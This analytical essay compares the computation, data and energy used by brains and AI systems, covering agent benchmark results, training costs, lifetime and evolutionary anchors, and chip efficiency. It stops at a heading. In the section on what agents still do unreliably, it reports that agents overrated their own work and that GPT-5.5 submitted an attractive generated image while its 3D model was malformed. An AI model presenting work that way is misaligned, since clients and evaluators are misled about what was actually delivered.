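*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, including building plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. The agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps without supervision, received each client's instructions and files. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the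 projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages don't apply to all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. But for the projects they kept, the machine and the person had the same task and the same standard to meet.

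METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR (2026) found that time horizons grew exponentially through 2025. It also enlarged its test, but only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. That is too few to say much about a model like Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days.

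The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### The computation used for one project

The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs:

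28.9 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1e20 FLOP

The best available guide to how much computation the agent used is the money spent running it. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and chose the limit so that most projects would finish within it. The agent used extended reasoning, and a second agent reviewed its work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out.

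Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so $150 buys 15 million tokens of input or 3 million of output. A real project uses a mixture. Fable 5's size is unknown, so the table gives figures for two assumed sizes, 100 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a trillion. The last column includes failed attempts. At a success rate of 15.8%, the agent makes about 6.3 attempts for every project a client would accept.

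| Active parameters and tokens | FLOP per attempt | Ratio, one attempt | Ratio, one accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion, 3 million output | 6e17 | 170 (1.7 to 17,000) | 27 (0.27 to 2,700) |
| 100 billion, 15 million input | 3e18 | 35 (0.35 to 3,500) | 5.5 (0.055 to 550) |
| 1 trillion, 3 million output | 6e18 | 17 (0.17 to 1,700) | 2.7 (0.027 to 270) |
| 1 trillion, 15 million input | 3e19 | 3.5 (0.035 to 350) | 0.55 (0.0055 to 55) |

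By the central estimate, one attempt takes less computation than a professional's brain uses, even if the model is very large. Counting failed attempts shrinks this advantage and may eliminate it. If Fable 5.2 used the same number of tokens per attempt, its higher success rate would multiply the last column by 2.6. When the text is long, attention could more than triple the agent's computation, as it does in Kimi K3. A person also has to check which projects failed, and each hour of checking adds 3.6e18 FLOP in their brain, more than a whole attempt in either of the first two rows.

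Individual projects can differ greatly from the averages. Suppose an agent with a trillion active parameters, running at 50 tokens a second, takes ten minutes to do coding that would take a person ten hours. The agent would use 6e16 FLOP and the person's brain would use 3.6e19 FLOP, a ratio of 600 (6 to 60,000). But some projects use many agents at once, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand others. A thousand copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro writing at the same time would use 1e16 FLOP/s, which is ten times the central estimate for a brain, so the ratio would be 0.1 (0.001 to 10).

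Everyday use of AI can already involve an amount of computation comparable to what a brain performs in a workday. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. If a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro had processed every token from scratch, it would have used 5e18 FLOP per employee per day. A brain performs about six times as much in eight hours (range 0.06 to 600 times). The true ratio is probably higher, because models can reuse computation from text they have already processed.

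### What agents still do unreliably

Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half of the projects. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of work by Fable 5.2's predecessor, and a client would have accepted none of them. One was a redesigned engagement ring that looked good at first, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely modelled.

Some failures are harder to spot. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators. Agents also tended to overrate their own work, which is why the critic helped. They struggled partly because they were bad at operating professional software. That may be changing, since Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld, a test of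 using ordinary computer programs.

Learning on the job is a more basic weakness. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model starts its hundredth project for a client with the same weights as its first. It can keep notes and reread them, but they lengthen its context, which increases the computation needed for each token it writes. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs and worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The Remote Labor Index can't measure what such experience is worth to an employer, because each project comes with everything needed to complete it.

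### Skill and memorised text

These results can be read as showing that broad ability already runs on less computation than a brain uses. The same model can produce a floor plan, a video and a working program, and the central ratios for the projects that agents complete are mostly above 1.

The other reading is that models do only part of what a brain does and make up for the rest with memorised text. Li cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that would be about a trillion bytes, as much as a million books of a million characters each. Storing all this takes hardly any FLOP, since fewer than 4% of the parameters are active for any token. A compute ratio therefore leaves out one of the main resources the model relies on. (The text and computation used in training are a further cost.)

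Li found that models of the same size hardly improved at recalling obscure facts from one generation to the next, but did improve on reasoning tests. By one estimate that Li cites, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on a widely used exam. Skills therefore take less computation than they used to, while facts need about as many parameters as before. This supports the first reading, because models of a given size should not have become much more capable if memorised facts explained most of what they can do. The exam is weak evidence by itself, since its questions have circulated online for years and may have been in the training data.

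The Remote Labor Index is better protected against memorisation. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and none of the descriptions can be found by searching the web, so agents are unlikely to be recalling finished answers. They may still rely heavily on memorised methods, such as the steps for modelling a room in a particular program, but professionals also learned many of those methods from tutorials.

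The second reading is more convincing for work that depends on things nobody has written down, such as how a particular firm handles its exceptions or what a client meant last time. A new employee picks these up over months. A model has no text to recall them from, and its weights don't change when it comes across them. The compute ratios above cover only self-contained projects, so they don't show how much computation a machine would need to learn a job this way.

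## Counting the cost of learning and evolution

The compute ratios for chess, speech, vision and language compare a trained machine with an experienced person, so they leave out the computation that produced each skill. Training ResNet-152, for example, took about 1e19 FLOP, enough for the trained network to label a billion pictures.

### What it took to train the machines

A network's training cost depends on its size and on how much data it processes. Running the network takes two FLOP per weight, and tracing errors backwards through it takes about four more. For a language model, this gives:

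training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3e24 FLOP. The largest Whisper speech recognition model needs about 1e11 FLOP to process a second of audio, and so about 3e11 to learn from it. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings, going through them between two and three times, so its training took about 2e21 FLOP.

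Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves produce their own data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games during its training, and Carlsmith adds that a larger version played 29 million. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000. Its successor AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. It examined 800 positions before each move, and its network needed roughly 3e9 FLOP per position. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both sides, the total is:

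4.4e7 games × 100 moves × 800 positions × 3e9 FLOP = about 1e22 FLOP

The hardware supports this figure. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first AI chips for nine hours to train AlphaZero, and in that time the chips could have performed at most 1.5e22 operations. AlphaZero ended up much stronger than any person, so reaching human level would have taken less computation.

Learning to walk takes far less computation. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground in 20 minutes on one graphics card, by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once. The copies walked for a total of about five weeks in simulated time. The card's peak speed was 4e13 FLOP/s, so it performed at most 5e16 FLOP during training. Most of this probably went into simulating the robot's body and the ground. A network the size of the wheeled robot's, with 193,000 weights, would need less than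 2e15 FLOP even if it processed every step ten times. Training a humanoid can take 20 times as many updates, or about two years of simulated time.

The largest language models are at the other extreme. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would take about 5e27 FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures, and Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Growth is also uneven. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept making each GPT model about 100 times larger than the last.

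### The computation in a lifetime

The simplest biological counterpart to training is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up and learning. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a study of when AI might transform the economy, allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Using the plausible range for the brain, we get a lifetime computation of between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. Only part of this should count towards any single skill. The table assumes that recognising objects and recognising speech each use 0.1% of the brain for the full billion seconds, and that a chess champion spends 20,000 hours on the game using the whole brain.

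| Machine | Training, FLOP | Human learning, FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1e19 | 1e21 | 100 (1 to 10,000) |
| Whisper Large | 2e21 | 1e21 | 0.5 (0.005 to 50) |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1e22 | 7e22 | 7 (0.07 to 700) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3e24 | 1e24 | 0.3 (0.003 to 30) |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 1e24 | 0.002 (0.00002 to 0.2) |
| Largest run of late 2026, extrapolated | 5e27 | 1e24 | 0.0002 (0.000002 to 0.02) |

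The ratio of the brain's computation to DeepSeek V3's was 270 when the model was writing text, but the ratio for learning is about a thousandth of that. Grok 4's ratio for learning stays below 1 even if the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s. The most capable machines therefore seem to need far more computation than a person to learn their work, although they use less to do it.

A language model also learns things no person does, such as dozens of languages and the basics of nearly every profession. A model that only had to know as much as one adult might need much less training. Developers are also making training more efficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If that applied evenly, reaching a given level of ability would take about 1/700 as much computation after six years.

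### The computation in evolution

A newborn's brain is the product of a long search by evolution. Cotra tried to estimate how much computation that search took by adding up the activity of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons appeared, some 600 million years (about 1e16 seconds) ago.

Most of the total comes from tiny worms. There are about 1e21 nematodes alive at any time, and Cotra assumes that each performs 1e4 FLOP/s, since the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP every second. Today's humans together come close, at 7e24, but for nearly all of evolution there were no humans. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

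1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

If the figure for a worm is as uncertain as the one for a human brain, the total lies between 1e39 and 1e43. Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated the total in 2023 and got an upper bound of 2e40. Grok 4's training used about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution by Cotra's figure, and its compute ratio is 2e14 (2e12 to 2e16). For the extrapolated run of late 2026, the ratio is 2e13 (2e11 to 2e15).

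One objection is that this counts the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in. Neurons can't evolve to do anything useful without something to sense and act on, just as a Go program can't learn without a board. Anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too.

How much simulating the environment adds depends on the detail required. Using 4e24 FLOP on the environment for every second of evolution would raise the total by less than half. That is almost 1e12 FLOP/s for each 10 m by 10 m square of the Earth's surface, enough for a fairly detailed physics simulation, but only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s for its own surroundings would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP. For the walking robot, simulating the physics probably took more than ten times as much computation as training the network, which suggests that the environment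 can easily account for most of the total.

The 1e41 figure may also be too high. Cotra points out that populations grew as large as their habitats could support, even if the search needed fewer animals, and that luck often decided which animals survived. An engineer could use fewer animals and tests that depend less on luck. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Biological Anchors*, regards the figure as an extreme upper bound because much of evolution, such as that of Australia's marsupials, contributed nothing to the human brain.

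### Which of the two does training replace?

Grok 4's training took 500 times as much computation as a lifetime of learning, but a 200-trillionth as much as evolution. The choice between these comparisons changes the ratio by 17 orders of magnitude, far more than the uncertainty about the brain's computation does.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that a training run corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. He likens the genome to the code that engineers write for training and running a network, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained network. Evolution wrote the genome, but engineers write the network's code themselves, so a training run doesn't have to repeat evolution's work.

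Byrnes gives two reasons to expect this to continue. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of random aircraft. And people designed all the well-known learning algorithms, apart from a few adjustable settings. These algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, such as the idea that something seen once will probably appear again. An image classifier needs automated training because it has to capture so many details of what trucks and trees look like, but the training method doesn't have to capture those details, so people can design it by hand.

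The size of the genome supports him. It holds about 750 million bytes, while recording the strengths of 1e14 synapses at four bits each would take 5e13 bytes, nearly 70,000 times as much. The genome is far too small to store a brain's finished weights, so most of them must come from development and experience.

But a short set of instructions can still build a lot of useful structure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in lecture slides that the brain comes mostly prepackaged. He points to the human brain region that specialises in faces, and to the gorilla Koko, who learned about 1,000 signs but no syntax. Laboratory animals also learn best when trainers adapt the task to the animals' instincts. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, Zador says that GPT-3 lacked a genome formed by millions of years of evolution.

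In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues found that waves of activity cross a mouse's retina before its eyes open, in patterns like those the animal will later see when it moves forwards. The waves help prepare the visual system to detect motion. The mouse's brain thus gets a kind of training data through evolution, while most artificial neural networks start with random weights.

Cotra gives only a 5% probability that lifetime computation is the best guide to what transformative AI needs. Even if it is, she expects training to take about 1,000 times that amount, or 1e27 FLOP, partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and solid objects. She also mentions Paul Christiano's comparison, in which human products took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

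Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that this counts the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s describes a computer imitating a brain, so it already includes any penalty for using a computer. He expects machines to need less than 1e24 FLOP, because engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could run it directly. For instance, one line of code that calculates a sine wave might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

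This reply depends on assumptions that Byrnes states but doesn't fully accept himself. He supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, which nobody has discovered yet but people could understand. If so, Grok 4's ratio is weak evidence of how much computation such a machine would need, but it is evidence against the idea that current methods learn as efficiently as people. Training runs have passed 1e26 FLOP, the top of the range for a human lifetime, and models still fail at much of the work people do.

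Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a position between the two. Evolution may have built many specific cost functions, which tell different parts of the cortex what to get better at, and the cortex may then learn the details during life. On this view, evolution did the job of the engineers who choose a network's design and training goals, so it should be compared with the computation used in AI research, including failed experiments, rather than with a single training run. Research also uses a lot of computation. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) points out that such centres let companies run more and larger experiments as well as final training runs.

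The better biological counterpart to a training run also depends on the skill. Evolution did not prepare people for chess in particular, so a champion's years of practice are a reasonable match for AlphaZero's training. A foal, however, can walk within about two hours of birth. If its brain performs a tenth of the computation of a human brain, it uses 7e17 FLOP in that time, or 14 times what the robot's training took (range 0.14 to 1,400). This ratio leaves out nearly all of the biological work, because the foal didn't learn to walk from nothing in two hours. Using evolution's 1e41 FLOP instead would include the computation of every worm that ever lived in the total for the foal's walking. For language and general work, a lifetime is the closer match to a training run, though it favours the brain by leaving out whatever the newborn already has.

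### Words and other experience

Machines also need more data than people, which is a separate matter from computation. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Cotra calculated that reading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens at human speed would take about 100 lifetimes. At the same speed, reading DeepSeek V3's would take about 5,000.

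Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that this comparison leaves out what children see. A person's two eyes send the brain perhaps 2.5 million bytes a second. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 1.4e14 bytes of visual data, more than twice the 6e13 bytes in DeepSeek V3's training text. Much of this visual data is repetitive, though, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason that people need so few words.

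The BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, many of them from conversation, including speech to children. The best entry in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly covered grammar and the understanding of short texts, so they don't show that such a model could draft a contract or repair a program.

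The winner also went through its text hundreds of times, which no child does. In the second round, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally did better, although the limit on data was the same. In the third round, they allowed at most ten passes through the text. However, repetition need not take much computation. A network with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words 500 times uses about 4e19 FLOP. If language takes 1% of the brain, a child uses about 4e21 FLOP on it by the age of 13, which is 100 times as much (range 1 to 10,000). For grammar alone, then, a network can learn from as many words as a child encounters without using more computation than the child.

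In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a single child. A camera on the child's head recorded 61 hours of video while the child was between 6 and 25 months old, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network was trained to match the words in the recordings with the pictures. Given a word, it could then pick the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The words were mostly common nouns such as "ball" and "car", which are easier to learn from pictures than verbs or grammar.

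### Copying a trained machine

A person's learning serves one brain, but a company can copy a trained network as often as its hardware allows. The full computation for each use is therefore:

FLOP per use = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of uses)

Training ResNet-152 doubles the computation per picture if the network labels a billion pictures, but adds only 0.1% if it labels a trillion. AlphaFold 2 took at most 7e21 FLOP to train, and also needed about 100,000 measured protein structures to learn from. DeepMind has since published its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Divided among those proteins, the training computation comes to less than 4e13 FLOP each, about 1% of what a single version of the network can use to predict the structure of a medium-sized protein.

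Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes (range 5 to 50,000). If a million copies did useful work, each copy's share of the training would be 5e20 FLOP, and the ratio of human to AI computation for learning would rise from 0.002 to 2,000 (range 20 to 2e5). But companies replace their models every year or so, while a trained person may work for 40 years and keep learning.

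Copying a trained system matters most for rare skills. Most children who study chess seriously never become champions, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. If there is one champion for every 10,000 people who each spend 20,000 hours on the game, the biological total is 7e26 FLOP, and AlphaZero's ratio rises from 7 to 70,000 (700 to 7e6). Counting all of that thinking toward one champion is rather unfair to biology, since the other players also enjoy the game and reach lower levels of skill. But each new champion has to learn the game from the beginning, while AlphaZero can be copied once it is trained.

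### Learning that machines inherit

Much of what machines learn comes from people who learned it first. People labelled the 1.3 million photographs that ResNet-152 trained on. If each photograph took ten seconds to label, the labellers' brains performed about 1e22 FLOP (1e20 to 1e24), a thousand times as much as the training itself. At one word a second, a good typing speed, the 11 trillion words in DeepSeek V3's training data would take about 350,000 years to write. The writers' brains would perform 1e28 FLOP in that time (1e26 to 1e30), about 3,000 times as much as the training, without counting the years the writers spent learning what they wrote about.

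These totals shouldn't count entirely toward the machine's computation, because the writers weren't working for the machine and people learn from the same books. Zador suggests in his slides that humans are no better at learning than other animals and mainly benefit from what their culture passes on. A child raised without language or teaching would not reach an adult's abilities on 1e24 FLOP either. AlphaZero is the clearest exception among the machines, because it started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself.

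## Energy, memory and speed

A machine can use fewer operations than a brain and still use more energy, because energy use also depends on how much energy each operation takes. The language model Kimi K3 needs about 1e13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, which gives a compute ratio of 100 (1 to 10,000). A V100 chip delivers about 5e13 FLOP/s in practice and draws 300 watts. On V100s, the arithmetic alone would therefore take 60 watts, three times the 20 watts a human brain uses.

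### Evolved and engineered devices

Paul Christiano compared several inventions with living things that do the same job. He found that the inventions typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance.

| Device | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
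| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy of making it | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Photodetector | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
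| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |

These are rough estimates. For the dialysis machine, Christiano averaged its power use over a week to get about 170 watts, and guessed from the kidneys' share of body mass that they use half a watt. For photodetectors, he took a 2003 camera sensor that used ten times the eye's power and had a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these gives a factor of 10,000, but he thought this overstated the eye's advantage, because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view. He shows no calculation for locomotion, but mentions an industrial robot arm that weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs 4 and lifts 20. A robot can therefore walk using a network that needs very little computation and still use far more energy to walk than an animal does.

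The sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases. Christiano points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody tries to build it.

### Operations per watt

If a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5e13 FLOP/s per watt, about 300 times as many as the V100. Christiano reduced this ratio to between 10 and 100 because the V100 moves more data for each operation and calculates with 16-bit numbers when 8 bits would probably be enough, and because he thought the brain might perform only 1e14 FLOP/s.

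Chips have improved a lot since then. NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips, which work out as follows:

| Hardware | FLOP/s per watt | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 1.7e11 | 300 (3 to 30,000) |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6e12 | 30 (0.3 to 3,000) |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7e12 | 7 (0.07 to 700) |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.4e13 | 4 (0.04 to 400) |

The Rubin figures include the power of the whole data centre, while the V100's include only the power of the chip, so the improvement is larger than the table suggests. However, the figures are based on peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

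With 8-bit numbers, Rubin chips could perform 1e15 FLOP/s on about 140 watts (1.4 watts to 14 kilowatts across the range of brain estimates). In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that this implies 4e20 operations a second at the efficiency of the average computer of the time, more than most estimates of the brain's computation. He warned that people can get any answer they want by assuming a number of operations and calculating the energy from it.

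Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, avoided FLOP and counted only spikes arriving at synapses:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5e12 to 3.5e13 operations per second per watt

Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used fell below even the lower bound, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or passed it. If current trends continue, he expects that within about a decade a digital multiplication will take no more energy than a synaptic operation. Rubin's 8-bit figure is already twice the lower bound. But chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If one synaptic operation does both, Rubin only just reaches the lower bound.

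### Energy per word and per answer

Comparing the energy used per finished piece of work avoids having to define an operation. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on recent NVIDIA chips. Assuming two tokens per word, the models used clearly less energy per word than a speaker's brain. He counted all of the brain's energy use toward speech because a speaker's brain can't stop seeing, hearing and keeping the body running.

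The models' advantage depends on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. A chip has to load a model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one load can serve every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula, which amounts to:

energy per token = m + k ÷ b

Here k is the energy of loading the weights, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy each request adds. If k were 100 joules and m were 1 joule, each token would take 101 joules with one user and 2 joules with a hundred. Larger batches also make every user wait longer for the next token. A brain serves only one person and can't spread its energy use this way, so a model running on a robot or laptop for a single user is the fairer comparison.

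In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 models, giving the chips as many requests as they could handle. One large model, with 22 billion active parameters, used roughly 3 joules per token, or 6 per word, the same as a person speaking. That counts only the energy used by the graphics chips. Google has reported that serving its models takes about 1.7 times as much energy in total as the chips use, which would bring the figure to about 10 joules per word.

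A model may also write a lot of reasoning before it answers. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. In long answers, later tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. The text written so far takes up memory, so fewer requests can be processed together, and the batch can shrink further as shorter answers finish.

Competition mathematics allows a comparison that includes this reasoning. The AIME, an American school contest, has 15 problems and lasts three hours. A contestant's brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time, or 5 watt-hours per correct answer if the contestant solves 12. The chips running models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient combination of model and hardware therefore used about a third of the brain's energy per correct answer, and the least efficient used ten times the brain's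 energy.

FLOP counts would have predicted these differences poorly. A model's arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to its active parameters, but Yang and Armour found only a weak to moderate correlation between active parameters and energy (0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would mean that models rank in the same order on both). Two models that wrote nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy.

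### Moving weights to the processor

A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to arriving spikes, so the brain never has to move that strength. A chip keeps most of a model's weights in memory separate from its processing units. The H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip, has 80 gigabytes of main memory but a shared cache of 50 megabytes next to its processing units, so it has to keep reloading a large model's weights from main memory.

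This limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity a single user can use. A Rubin chip can perform 1.75e16 8-bit operations a second but read only 1.92e13 bytes, which is about 900 operations for each byte read. An 8-bit weight fills one byte and takes two operations per token, so the chip has to process about 450 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. Serving a single user would use about 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity.

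Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes ten Rubin chips, which hold 288 gigabytes apiece. Their share of the data centre's power is 25 kilowatts, more than 1,000 times what a brain uses, although chips that are mostly waiting for data draw less than their full share. One user needs only about 1e13 FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of what the ten chips can do. If a thousand people shared the chips, the power would fall to 25 watts per person, but the system would need extra memory to store each user's earlier tokens.

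Matching the brain's storage would take far more hardware. Olin-Ammentorp multiplied the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, an estimate of how much information a synapse's size can hold, and got 59 to 590 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 200 to 2,000 Rubin chips, which would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts. Even 200 chips could perform 3.6e18 FLOP/s, far more than the central estimate of what imitating one brain requires. Nobody knows whether a machine needs that much storage to do what a brain does, and Kimi K3 does a lot of general work with a small fraction of it.

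AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring communication directly, in traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer can follow connections in a large network. Chip makers now also focus less on arithmetic. NVIDIA said at Hot Chips 2026 that tokens per watt matter more than raw FLOPS for AI agents, and that adding arithmetic capacity to a chip is not enough, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

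### Slow neurons working in parallel

Neurons are about a million times slower than a chip's clock. The brain makes up for this by running billions of them at once, which suits some methods much better than others. If each step takes about 10 milliseconds, a person who recognises an object in 100 milliseconds has time for only about ten steps in a row.

Some ways of saving computation depend on speed that the brain doesn't have, because they need many steps in sequence. A chess engine can skip a position because of what it found in an earlier one, so it has to examine positions largely in order. Stockfish can examine 100,000 positions in well under a second, while a brain has time for only about 18,000 sequential steps in three minutes.

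### Is the brain near the physical limits?

Jacob Cannell argues that brains are slow because slowness saves energy. He estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts and need the kind of cooling a modern graphics chip does. He also thinks a conventional computer of the brain's size could not perform the same operations with much less energy.

His argument starts from Landauer's limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts per erased bit at room temperature. Cannell says that a reliable device needs closer to 1 electronvolt, or about 1e-19 joules. He treats a wire as a row of tiny segments, each about a nanometre long, and charges this energy every time a bit passes through one. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, which is 1e18 nanometres:

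1e18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 1e-19 joules = 1 watt

He adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. A synapse represents its strength by the number of charged particles that cross it, and he estimates that an operation with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. The total is within roughly a factor of ten of the 10 watts or so he thinks the brain spends on computing.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so even very reliable erasure can use less than 1 electronvolt. An 8-bit multiplication doesn't need thousands of charged particles, and its minimum energy when done digitally is about 0.3 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.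 Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. That claim is much weaker, because it depends on what engineers can build and not only on the laws of physics.

The wiring estimate has a problem even for conventional hardware. Cannell, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Eli Tyre funded prizes for the best technical criticism of Cannell's argument. One winner, spxtr, calculated that a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long loses about 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lower bound was about 10 femtojoules. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected the idea that bits are copied from segment to segment, because the voltage rises almost simultaneously all along a short wire. Cannell replied that thicker wires can save energy but take up space, which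 is scarce in a chip or a skull. That may explain why brains and chips have the wires they do, but it makes the bound a design trade-off. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had once given a talk on Cannell's view and was now much more sceptical, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted also had doubts. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Sandberg shows that how close the brain seems to be to the limit depends heavily on what one counts. In one simple model of a neuron, each spike loses about one bit of information. At roughly 1e11 spikes a second, a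 brain operating at Landauer's limit would need less than a billionth of a watt, about 11 orders of magnitude less than the brain uses.

### Efficient hardware running a wasteful method

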